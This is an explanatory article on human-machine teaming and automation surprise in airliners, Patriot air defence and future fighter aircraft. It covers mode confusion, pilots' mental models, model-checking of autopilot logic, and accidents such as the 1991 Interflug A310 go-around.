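# Human-machine teaming in aviation and defence, and the problem of automation surprise

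## What it means for people and machines to work as a team

A human-machine team, also called a human-autonomy team or human-AI team, consists of people and automated systems with interdependent roles and a common goal. In the early 1980s Boeing fitted its 757 and 767 airliners with computers that could steer the aircraft along a planned route and descent. In the same years the US Army brought in Patriot, a missile system whose computers can run much of an air-defence engagement. Air forces now expect fighter pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft that fly with them. In each case a person sets goals for a machine, the machine does much of the work, and the person knows what it is doing mainly from a display.

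People and machines usually work well together. *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation*, from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, credits automation with contributing substantially to airline safety worldwide. But now and then the machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect, and the operator notices only after the behaviour has begun. Researchers call this an automation surprise.

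### A descent in an airliner

A jet is in cruise, about half an hour from landing. Before departure, the pilots typed their route into the flight management system (FMS), the computer that navigates and calculates speeds and altitudes. Each pilot has a keyboard and a small screen for this. Now they load the airport's published arrival procedure, which sets altitude and speed limits at named points, and enter the forecast winds.

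The FMS then builds the descent backwards from the runway. Miller (2010) set out the steps in *Vertical Navigation (VNAV)*, written for the research organisation MITRE. The path first follows the angle of the final approach, typically about three degrees, up and away from the airport until it reaches an altitude limit. One point may require exactly 4,000 feet, the next 8,000 feet or lower, and another between 10,000 and 12,000 feet. The computer fits the path to each limit in turn and leaves room to slow down, for instance to 250 knots below 10,000 feet. Above the last limit, it computes a path that the aircraft can follow at an economical speed with its engines at or near idle. The point where this path meets the cruising altitude is the top of descent.

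When the aircraft reaches that point, it should start down without further action by the crew. The FMS supplies the targets, the autopilot moves the control surfaces and the autothrottle sets engine power. According to Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, the system holds the path by raising or lowering the nose and controls speed with thrust. If an unforecast headwind slows the aircraft, the autothrottle adds power. An unforecast tailwind is harder to correct, because engines at idle have almost no power left to take away. The aircraft speeds up, and as it nears its maximum operating speed, the system leaves the path and flattens the descent. The designers intended this, but it can surprise a pilot who believes that the automation always stays on the path.

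The crew has engaged a mode, a setting that determines how an automated system responds to a given input or situation. Vertical Navigation (VNAV) follows the computed descent, and Lateral Navigation (LNAV) follows the route across the ground. Suppose an air traffic controller now tells the crew to turn left and stop descending at 12,000 feet. Retyping the plan would take too long, so the pilots use the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons, to dial in a heading and an altitude and select simpler modes such as Heading Select and Level Change. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five methods of changing altitude in such a cockpit, each with its own rules.

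Modes also change by themselves. When a descending aircraft reaches the selected altitude, the autopilot levels it off and holds that altitude. Other automatic changes protect the aircraft. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot can select Vertical Speed mode to hold a chosen rate of climb or descent, but if that rate takes the airspeed out of its permitted range, the system reverts to Level Change. The rate of descent may then change sharply without any input from the pilots.

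The crew reads all this from the flight mode annunciator, the strip on a pilot's display that names the active and armed autopilot and autothrottle modes. An armed mode takes over once some condition is met. In *Recommendation 16-3*, an industry committee advising the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote that these annunciations depict "who is doing what", and complained that manufacturers had made the crew's task harder with so many interrelated modes. Some airlines have told pilots to call out every mode change. The committee found that this improves awareness in trials, but that crews drop the callouts when they get busy, which is when an unnoticed change matters most.

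Mode awareness means knowing which mode the automation is in, what it is doing and what it will do next. An operator who reads the mode label correctly has only part of that knowledge. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. Sarter and Woods described an airliner in which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a descent angle through one display, where a target of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees. At 250 knots over the ground, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 1,100 feet a minute, so a crew that mistook the mode could descend more than twice as fast as it meant to.

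### The air-defence console and the fighter

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe two people working in the station. One officer identifies the objects on the screen and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, calls this work supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and stepping in when necessary. It describes a shift from gun crews who engaged one target after another to operators who manage a pool of missiles while software does much of the sorting.

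Patriot also has modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must order each engagement, so the system does not fire if they do nothing. In automatic mode, the computer can complete an engagement while the crew monitors, so it may fire unless they intervene. Hawley and colleagues placed such arrangements on engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the computer acts on its own suggestion only if the operator approves. At level six, the operator has a limited time to veto the action, and at level ten, the computer ignores the operator. Fast ballistic missiles push crews toward the higher levels, which can lead to fratricide (friendly fire), the mistaken destruction of one's own side's forces.

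An airline pilot can at least feel the aircraft level off, but the Patriot crew has little besides the screen to give them situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. According to Hawley and colleagues, operators who move from direct control to supervision usually lose this awareness, and their manual skills decay.

The fighter pilot's version of the job is newer. A collaborative combat aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft that flies missions with a crewed one and takes direction from it. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, expects pilots to do less flying and more commanding of the mission, supervising the uncrewed aircraft and settling who has authority over what. Unlike an airliner's autopilot, the uncrewed aircraft is connected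 to the pilot by a data link that can lag, degrade or come under attack, so the pilot may be seeing what the aircraft was doing some seconds ago. Midwood offers a framework for research and reports no trial of it.

Such an aircraft would also need autonomy, the ability to choose among courses of action under uncertainty. An uncrewed aircraft that picks its own way around an unexpected radar is autonomous in this sense. Automation in the narrow sense only carries out predetermined functions, such as an autopilot levelling off at 12,000 feet.

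### Tools, supervised systems and team members

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, asked why a pilot will readily trust an autopilot but balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a human wingman, when the pilot's life depends on both machines. They argued that the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily verify, much like a lift taking a passenger to a chosen floor, whereas the pilot has to cede control to the drone and believe that it will help when needed.

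The comparison is partly right, but a lift is more like Heading Select than VNAV, because wind can disrupt a VNAV descent in a way that it cannot disrupt a lift. The same cockpit equipment can relate to its user in different ways. When a pilot dials in a heading and the autopilot holds it, the autopilot is a tool. When the pilot programs a whole descent and watches the aircraft fly it, the automation is a supervised system, and it can carry out a long sequence of actions before anyone discovers that the instructions were wrong. Capability alone does not make a machine a teammate, as Midwood puts it. A team member would have a role that depends on the pilot's, and the two would adjust to each other.

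Regulators describe automation more modestly. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is still active guidance for airlines, treats automated systems as a set of tools and leaves responsibility for the flight path with the pilots at all times. Each pilot must be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. The FAA warns that an airline whose policy covers only how to use the automation can end up shifting that responsibility onto the machine. Researchers disagree about whether "teammate" is the right word, but the requirements they derive from human teamwork are useful either way.

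### What teamwork requires

The best-known list of requirements for teamwork comes from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They started with how people work together, and argued that participants in a joint activity must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they can use to interpret each other's signals.

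The agreement, which they called the Basic Compact, is usually tacit and needs constant upkeep. Each party gives up some short-term aims for the joint one, repairs misunderstandings as they arise and gives notice before dropping out. Common ground also takes effort. At an army exercise, the researchers watched a critical event appear on a large shared display. The display did not show who had noticed the event, so the brigade commander phoned to check whether one of his staff had.

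Icing shows how an automated system can fail as a teammate. When ice reduces lift on one wing, the autopilot holds the aircraft level with more and more control input. A human copilot would mention how hard the aircraft was pulling, but the autopilot keeps correcting without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of its authority. If the crew takes over then, it does so late and unprepared. Alarms set at a fixed threshold are an unreliable remedy because, as Klein and colleagues pointed out, they take no account of circumstances and so usually trip too early or too late.

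A machine that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, and the operator may then hesitate to adapt to it. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make with each other, and they asked designers for restricted versions of it.

Others have shortened the list or extended it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers must build in from the start: users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they can redirect it fluently. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew a set of design rules from 120 articles. They revised the set to fourteen rules after eight practitioners, and then another thirteen, had tried it on real designs.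 The practitioners' comments are evidence about whether designers can apply the rules, but the study did not measure whether teams work better with the resulting machines.

All of these requirements depend on people's mental models. A mental model is an operator's internal picture of how the machine works, which the operator uses to predict its behaviour. Team members have a shared mental model when their pictures of the task and of each other overlap enough for them to coordinate. Lyons and colleagues cite research showing that human teams perform better with a shared mental model, and they expect the same of teams that include machines.

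The interface has to keep those pictures up to date in both directions. The operator needs to know the machine's present mode and targets, what it will do next and why, and how certain it is, and needs some warning as it approaches its limits. The machine needs to be given the purpose of the task, the limits on its authority and, in more ambitious designs, some indication of how busy or attentive the operator is. A two-way (or bidirectional) interface shows the machine's state and intentions and also takes in the operator's intent or condition. It is a cognitive interface if it estimates the operator's mental state, such as workload, and adapts to it. An airliner's interface takes in only limited information from its pilots. Pilots can enter a new altitude in the FMS, but not the controller's reason for it or what they expect to happen next.

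Transparency is how far an interface shows what the machine is doing and why, the outcome it predicts and its level of confidence. More transparency does not always help. Midwood suggests that in combat a recommendation with its rationale, confidence and next action may serve a pilot better than an exhaustive explanation. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment in which people complied twice as often with a computer's proposal to reroute a drone when they could see the reason for it, but greater compliance is an improvement only if the proposals are good. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a machine as much as its abilities in the circumstances warrant. Too much reliance shows up as automation complacency, when people check the system too little, and as automation bias, when they accept its output instead of looking for information themselves.

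### How researchers came to study automation surprise

The subject goes back to Earl Wiener of the University of Miami, who spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports that the pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected workload and error. In questionnaires from 1986 and 1987, about 55 per cent of volunteers with more than a year on the type agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20 per cent said there were modes and features they did not understand. Wiener called automation clumsy when it added work when crews were already busiest.

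Such ratings show that surprise was common, but not what had happened. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, therefore asked pilots of the 737-300 to describe specific events. In one, a controller had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They complied but left the old cruising altitude in the FMS. Later the aircraft reached the displayed top of descent with autopilot, autothrottle and VNAV engaged, but stayed level. While the pilots worked out why, the airspeed fell from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the FMS commanded 6,000 feet a minute to catch up with its path, the speed rose to the maximum limit, and the manoeuvre set off an alert at air traffic control.

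Sarter and Woods then worked with Charles Billings of NASA, who had argued in 1991 for what he called human-centred automation. He defined it as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives" (quoted in a National Academies report). Their handbook chapter was titled *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). A year later, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) described how a surprise develops. A wrong entry or an unnoticed mode change opens a gap between what the automation is set up to do and what the crew thinks it is set up to do. The gap may have no visible effect for a long time. Then the aircraft does something odd, and the crew asks "What is it doing now?", as pilots had been asking since Wiener's day.

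Woods and Sarter concluded that the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions come together:

- the machine acts without an immediately preceding command from its user;
- the user's mental model of how it works in that situation has gaps;
- the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

The missed descent fits all of them. The aircraft was supposed to start descending by itself, on instructions the crew had entered long before. The pilots did not connect the old cruising altitude with the descent. The indications they looked at gave them no reason to suspect trouble, since the aircraft had reached the displayed point and every system was engaged.

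Woods and Sarter drew these conditions from simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and accident investigations, much of this work their own. This evidence broadly supports the pattern, but it is weaker support for any claim about how much each condition adds, because reports of surprise accumulate while uneventful flights under the same conditions mostly leave no record. They also found that most such breakdowns have no serious consequence, since crews catch them. More troublingly, crews usually catch them by noticing that the aircraft is flying wrongly, and seldom from the displays. The time left to recover then depends on where the aircraft is, and in a few accidents there was too little.

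## How operators form a mental model of a machine, and how its errors can be computed

Woods and Sarter counted gaps in the user's mental model among the conditions for surprise. Some of those gaps come from how people learn the machine. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots where their knowledge of automation came from. The pilots mostly named their airline's initial and recurrent training, its written materials and their own experience. First officers gave more credit than captains to the flying lessons they took before joining an airline, perhaps because training aircraft now carry more automation.

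A pilot can have a useful model of an autopilot without knowing its engineering. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, listed what a pilot should know about each mode: what it controls, where it gets its data about the aircraft, where it gets its targets, and what it does when it reaches them. The pilot must then combine this knowledge with the current state of the flight. Expectations can therefore be wrong because the pilot misunderstands the mode or because the pilot applies a correct understanding to the wrong facts. For example, a crew that mistakes a 2.5-degree descent for one of 2,500 feet a minute may understand both modes.

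Operators learn only part of what a machine does. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, point out that every display and manual is a reduced description of the machine's behaviour. A complete description would in principle let the user always track the machine correctly, but it would be far too big to use. Designers must therefore decide what to leave out, and they have mostly done so by intuition.

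In *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results* (1998), Denis Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, tried to write down every rule by which four of the Boeing 737's vertical modes arm, engage and disengage. Javaux worked with the training department of the Belgian airline Sabena. The operations manual scattered the rules for a single mode over several sections, left some out and got others wrong, so Javaux also needed the maintenance training manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and several simulator sessions to complete the set. The four modes had 44 rules in total, and Javaux estimated that the whole aircraft has more than 100, or even 200.

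Flying the aircraft does not always correct a pilot's mental model, because the display can also mislead. For example, when a 737 descending in VNAV reaches an intermediate altitude that the pilot has selected on the mode control panel, it levels off and the flight mode annunciator shows Altitude Hold as the vertical mode. VNAV is still engaged, but the only clue is the thrust annunciation in the next column, which shows that the flight management computer is still setting the speed. Instructors knew about this, but Javaux did not find it in the operations manual.

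### Why rare conditions drop out

Javaux first looked for an explanation in the complexity of the rules. One rule applies while the autopilot is capturing an altitude (easing the aircraft into level flight). If the pilot then selects a new altitude more than 100 feet from the old one, Vertical Speed mode engages. To apply this rule, a pilot checks whether a capture is under way, whether the selected altitude has changed, and whether the change exceeds 100 feet, stopping at the first condition that fails. If each condition is as likely to be true as false, the pilot makes an average of 1 + ½ + ¼, or 1.75, checks.

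This measure picked out some rules that pilots do find difficult, but Javaux concluded that it could not explain the gaps in their knowledge. It counts the work of applying a rule, on the assumption that the pilot remembers the whole rule. Javaux argued that the gaps are better explained by how often pilots encounter each rule and each of its conditions.

Pilots remember a rule poorly if it seldom applies. The 737's automatic reversion from Vertical Speed to Level Change is so rare in normal flying that some pilots do not know it exists. Pilots can also forget one condition of a common rule if that condition is true nearly every time they use the rule, because they have no occasion to notice that it matters.

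Javaux's clearest case is the Altitude Hold button, which makes the aircraft level off unless the autopilot is following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Pilots press this button several times in a normal flight but almost never while on the glideslope, so they remember only that it levels the aircraft. If a controller then asks for a level-off on final approach, the pilot may press the button repeatedly without result. The correct procedure is to disconnect the autopilot, switch off both flight directors (the displays that give steering guidance), reconnect the autopilot and only then press the button.

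Javaux's second mechanism is inference from similar cases. People look for regularities among the rules they have to remember, which makes a rule easier to learn if it fits the pattern but distorts it if it does not. A go-around, in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away, seems to involve both mechanisms. With two autopilots engaged, the aircraft climbs in Go-Around mode, but it captures the altitude set for it only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the mode engaged, and if the tailplane's trim is suitable for flight on one autopilot. Go-arounds are rare, and when they happen both conditions are usually true. Some pilots therefore assume that Go-Around mode captures an altitude just as Level Change and Vertical Speed do. If either condition is false, the aircraft climbs through the altitude, and a pilot who trusts the automation may not be watching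 for it.

Javaux's example of a rejected take-off, taken from Sarter and Woods, fits the same pattern. Pilots usually practise it at high speed, where pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the autothrottle. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle stays connected, so the levers move forward again if the pilot pulls them back and lets go.

Javaux's account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly retrospective. Javaux already knew about many of the gaps from Sarter and Woods, from Sabena's instructors and from informal observation in the simulator. Instructors estimated the frequencies, and some of them rarely flew ordinary services. A harder test would be to predict the gaps on an unfamiliar aircraft before questioning its pilots. The account implies that flying more hours will do little to fill the gaps, since most of those hours repeat the common cases. This is consistent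 with Mauro and colleagues' finding that flight experience did not predict which pilots could explain an automation surprise, though other theories could also account for that finding.

### What the members of a team have to share

Javaux's rules describe a machine, but team members also need to know about each other. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, divides a shared mental model into four parts: the task, the equipment, the team members' abilities, and their roles and ways of interacting. For a fighter pilot directing an uncrewed aircraft, these might be the purpose of the mission, how the aircraft's sensors and software work, what the pilot and the aircraft each do badly, and when the aircraft must request permission.

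Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, note that team members may know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand those differences well enough to coordinate. Sometimes they need only know who has the relevant knowledge. For example, an air-defence officer can work with an assistant without matching its skill with radar tracks, but needs to know when its assessment of a track is uncertain.

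Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research also doubt that shared knowledge is enough. Plans and records stay the same while the work changes, and people keep up by asking, acknowledging and correcting one another. On this view, coordination depends mainly on communication, which keeps producing shared knowledge. They cite a 2024 study in which language models, asked to write turns in a conversation, made fewer of the moves people use to check that they have understood each other, and appeared to assume common ground instead. Another study they cite found that giving AI agents background files raised the cost of running them and did not generally improve their success.

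Their own evidence comes from two studies of teams doing scientific and machine-learning work and from their experience with a shared workspace, and they present it as illustration, not as a test. Although a pilot with seconds to act cannot hold a long conversation with an autopilot, the argument applies surprisingly well to the missed descent that Sarter and Woods recorded. A human colleague who had heard the controller might have asked about the old cruising altitude, but the computer could not detect the conflict.

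Operators still need a mental model of a machine even when it can communicate with them. The pilots in that case could have checked the computer's cruising altitude on one of their own screens at any time, but they did not know that it mattered.

### Running the machine and the user's model side by side

If a surprise comes from a difference between the machine and the user's model of it, an analyst can write both down and compare them. Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel and Asaf Degani of NASA developed a method for doing this and illustrated it with a simplified vehicle transmission.

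The analyst first describes the machine as a state-transition system, which lists the machine's states and the events that move it from each state to another. The transmission has eight states, grouped into three gears. Low gear has three internal states, L1, L2 and L3, which differ in torque, and the transmission moves between them automatically. The driver changes gear by pushing a lever up or down.

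Next the analyst decides what the user has to keep track of. Here the driver must know which gear the transmission is in and which one it will enter next, but not which internal state it is in. The analyst then writes the user's model as a smaller state-transition system, using only information from the display and the manual. The simplest version has three states: Low, Medium and High. It includes some machine events individually, groups others under a shared label, and omits the rest.

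Then both systems run on the same events. Call the machine's state *q* and the state of the user's model *p*. The analysis starts from the initial pair (*q*, *p*) and follows every event that could happen next. If the interface shows the event, both members of the pair change. If the interface hides it, the machine moves to a new state *q′* and the user's model stays at *p*. The analyst repeats this for each new pair until no more turn up, and checks all of them for two kinds of mismatch:

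- In an error state, the user's model indicates one mode and the machine is in another.
- In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the interface shows but that has no counterpart in the user's model.

The three-state model of the transmission fails this test. Pushing the lever up from L1 or L2 leads to medium gear, but from L3 it leads to high gear. All three states look the same to the driver, who therefore cannot tell which gear comes next. Showing all eight states would solve the problem but clutter the display. Heymann and Degani looked for the smallest description that is still correct. In this case, the display can split Low into two states, one that leads to Medium and one that leads to High.

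Ambiguity can also come from the specification, before anyone designs a display. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, examined a vehicle system and found 23 transitions for which the specification allowed more than one outcome, all caused by three ambiguities. Two manufacturers could follow such a specification and build vehicles that behave differently. Byrnes and Sturton also found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed of the system's state.

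### A level-off cancelled by a turn of a wheel

The best-known worked example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer of NASA described one crew that had broken off an approach and levelled at 2,100 feet when a controller cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the autopilot to capture that altitude, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to Indicated Air Speed mode, in which the autopilot climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant.

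Three seconds later, the autopilot switched by itself to Altitude Capture mode, and the annunciator window that had shown the armed altitude went blank. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This switched the autopilot back to Vertical Speed mode, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at full rate. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and pressed Altitude Hold. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet as a voice warning sounded.

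The captain was wrong about the cause. The capture had armed and begun, but turning the wheel during the capture cancelled the level-off. Earlier in the climb, the same movement would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, used this case to show that a computer can find such traps. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes the autopilot with two variables. The first is the pitch mode, which is Vertical Speed, Indicated Air Speed, Altitude Capture or Altitude Hold. The second records whether capture is armed. A third variable represents the pilot's mental model and records only whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at the selected altitude. The rules are as follows.

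| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects Vertical Speed, Indicated Air Speed or Altitude Hold | Changes to that pitch mode | No change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if already armed | Level-off expected, or no longer expected |
| Aircraft nears the selected altitude | If capture is armed, changes to Altitude Capture and disarms it | No change |
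| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If in Altitude Capture, or if capture is armed, changes to Altitude Hold with capture disarmed | Level-off complete |

The pilot's model leaves out Altitude Capture mode altogether. That is not a mistake in itself. A pilot may know that the mode exists and reasonably regard it as the way the autopilot carries out a level-off. The question is whether this simplification can ever lead to a wrong prediction. Rushby expressed the condition for agreement as a formula that should hold in every state:

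*level-off expected* = (*capture armed* OR *pitch mode is Altitude Capture*)

Rushby then gave the description to Murφ, a model checker from Stanford University that applies the rules in every possible order and stops when the formula fails. Murφ took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time to produce the first three steps below. The last row follows from the same rules.

| Step | Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Autopilot set to level off | Pilot expects level-off |
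|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start of climb | Vertical Speed | No | No | No |
| 1 | Pilot arms capture | Vertical Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Altitude Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Pilot turns the vertical-speed wheel | Vertical Speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |
| 4 | Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Vertical Speed | No | No, so it keeps climbing | No, because the level-off should now be complete |

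At step 2, the autopilot disarms capture, which does no harm as long as it stays in Altitude Capture mode. Once step 3 takes it out of that mode, the autopilot will no longer stop the climb, but the pilot has had no reason to change expectations.

The obvious repair is to keep capture armed until the aircraft has reached its altitude. Palmer and Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had proposed this after examining the logic by hand. With the repair, capture is still armed after step 2. Turning the wheel at step 3 changes the climb but leaves capture armed, so the autopilot changes to Altitude Hold at step 4 and the surprise no longer occurs.

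But when Rushby ran the repaired version, Murφ found another problem. The repair also made the autopilot disarm capture whenever it entered Altitude Hold, so if a pilot armed capture and then pressed Altitude Hold to level off temporarily, the autopilot would cancel the capture while the pilot still expected it. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they had warned that their repair might have side effects. Rushby changed the rule so that pressing Altitude Hold suspends the capture instead of cancelling it.

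The next run exposed a third problem. Pressing the capture button a second time during a capture disarmed it, but the aircraft went on levelling off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button at that point. Murφ then explored all seven remaining states and found no disagreement. Four pitch modes with capture armed or disarmed would make eight states, but the repaired logic rules out capturing an altitude while disarmed.

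Rushby also tested a change to the display. To model forgetting, Rushby added an event that can reverse the pilot's expectation at any time, which produced many errors. Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and assumed that the pilot looks at it before every action. With this light and the repaired logic, the pilot's expectation was correct after every action the pilot took.

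The light protects pilots only if they look at it, and the MD-88 already had something similar. Its annunciator window went blank when the capture began, a tenth of a second before the captain moved the wheel. No one could have noticed this and reacted in that time. Changing the logic is the stronger remedy because it works whether or not the pilot is looking.

A label on the control itself might work better than a light elsewhere. In *Autopilot Tutor*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues built a training program around a model of a real autopilot's software. Its simulated panel labels each knob or wheel with what it will do at that moment, and the label changes as the aircraft enters the capture region. During a capture, turning the vertical-speed wheel in effect commands the aircraft to fly away from the selected altitude, and nothing on the real panel indicates this. The real autopilot's annunciator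 is little help afterwards, since it can show the same words whether or not a climb will stop at the selected altitude. Sherry and colleagues planned to compare the tutor with ordinary manuals but had not yet done so.

Pilots' knowledge of capture modes is uneven. Mauro and colleagues asked 89 pilots to explain a related case, in which the aircraft receives a new altitude during a capture and keeps climbing. About half gave only acceptable explanations.

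### What the computation cannot settle

Rushby's example shows that exhaustive search can find a trap that test flights might miss, and the traps that a repair creates. A test pilot represents other pilots better than a three-variable model does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. The example does not establish how the MD-88 behaves in general, because Rushby wrote the rules to explain the method and did not know whether they matched the real autopilot.

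The method also needs a model of the machine as the user understands it, which cannot be observed directly. Rushby argued that a plausible model is enough, because the aim is to find designs that are likely to cause errors, not to describe any particular pilot. Such a model can come from training materials. Rushby also proposed simplifying the training model in the way Javaux's theory predicts, then checking the result against the machine. Javaux's version of the Altitude Hold rule would fail this check. If the pilot pressed the button with the aircraft on the glideslope, the pilot's model would change to Altitude Hold while the autopilot continued to follow the beam, which is an error state in Heymann and Degani's sense.

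If the comparison finds no errors, then this user's model never conflicts with this description of the machine. A pilot may still be surprised if they have a different model, are too busy to recall the right one, or, as theories of complacency and sensemaking suggest, stop checking or misread what the aircraft is doing.

Another difficulty is the number of states, which can double with each additional yes-or-no variable. Ten variables allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. When Rushby wrote, model checkers could already handle tens of millions of states routinely, and sometimes far more. But altitude and speed vary continuously, so an analyst has to reduce them to a few categories such as "near" and "arrived". In their review of the field, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu therefore describe the method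 as proving things about "an appropriately scaled model" of a system.

Scaling down discards information. Rushby's model has no clock, so it leaves out the tenth of a second that made the captain's error almost unavoidable. The search finds sequences the model allows but not how often they will happen, and some may be physically impossible. A finding that no mismatch exists still holds, because a real aircraft can do fewer things than the model allows, but the impossible sequences can produce false alarms that someone has to sort out. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the search with a simulation of pilots and aircraft over time to get some of the benefits of both.

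Machine learning creates a more basic problem. Rushby could model the autopilot because its designers had given it a few modes with fixed rules. A neural network that recommends a route or classifies a radar track has no such modes, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. Engineers can still describe the conventional software around the network, including the conditions under which it may act or must hand back control. A model checker can search that software for mode confusion, but the search does not cover the network's outputs.

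### Two decision loops

For systems of this kind, some engineers analyse the points of contact between person and machine instead of the machine's internal logic. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat the person and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds. "Left shifting" means moving an activity to an earlier stage of a project, in this case so that designers look for failures before building anything.

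The analyst begins with a diagram that has one lane for the person and one for the machine, and marks every point where an action by one gives the other something to observe. For each point, the analyst works through a general list of possible failures and adapts the relevant ones to the application. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The first part of the list concerns the person, who may use the machine's output as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The second part is a set of questions about the output. How often is it acceptable, and do the unacceptable cases follow a pattern? Does the same input always produce the same output, and does a small change in the input produce a large change in the output? Does the machine handle and report uncertainty? Does its performance decline gradually when conditions move outside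 those it was designed for?

Larwood and colleagues tried this on an imaginary AI system that helps an air traffic controller fit an unplanned landing into the sequence. They took the idea from a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. The controller can accept the system's recommended sequence or use another one. Two possible failures are that the recommendation keeps changing while the controller is reading it, and that the controller cannot understand it in the time available.

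The second failure might come from unusual traffic at the edge of what the system was designed for, or from a recommendation that shifts with every small change in the data. The controller first loses the benefit of the advice. If the failure happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the system even when it is right, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. The system could warn the controller when it nears the limits of its design, although Larwood and colleagues admit that those limits are hard to detect. Designers can steady an unstable output by adding hysteresis, so that the output changes only after the input has moved clearly past the switching point. Managers could also watch for controllers who accept or reject unusually many recommendations.

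The method covers failures that a table of modes would miss, including those of systems whose inner workings nobody can write down, but it is much less exact than Rushby's. Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for the tracing, and no program checks every combination, so the result depends on which failures the analyst thinks of. They applied the method to an invented system and did not compare its predictions with real controllers' experience.

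## Airline accidents in which automation surprised the crew

Accidents in which automation surprised the crew fall into three types. In some, the automation worked as its designers intended, but the crew misread it. In others, it worked correctly on false data from a sensor. In a third type, the aircraft had an automatic function that the pilots did not know existed, as in the first crash of the Boeing 737 MAX. Better displays and training can help crews that misread a mode. False sensor data calls for a second sensor to check the first, and the manual has to describe a function before pilots can learn about it.

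### Pulling against the autopilot

On 11 February 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was about to land in Moscow when the controller told the crew to go around because the runway was not clear. The pilots selected go-around mode and the autopilot began a normal climb. After 41 seconds, the captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing that this would disengage the autopilot, but it did not do so in go-around mode. To maintain the climb, the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that balances the aircraft, to raise the nose.

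The autopilot disconnected only after the aircraft had reached the selected altitude, and the pilots did not notice. The aircraft was now trimmed for a steep climb, with its engines at take-off thrust. It went through four cycles of near-vertical climb, stall and dive in about six minutes before the pilots regained control. None of the 109 people on board was injured.

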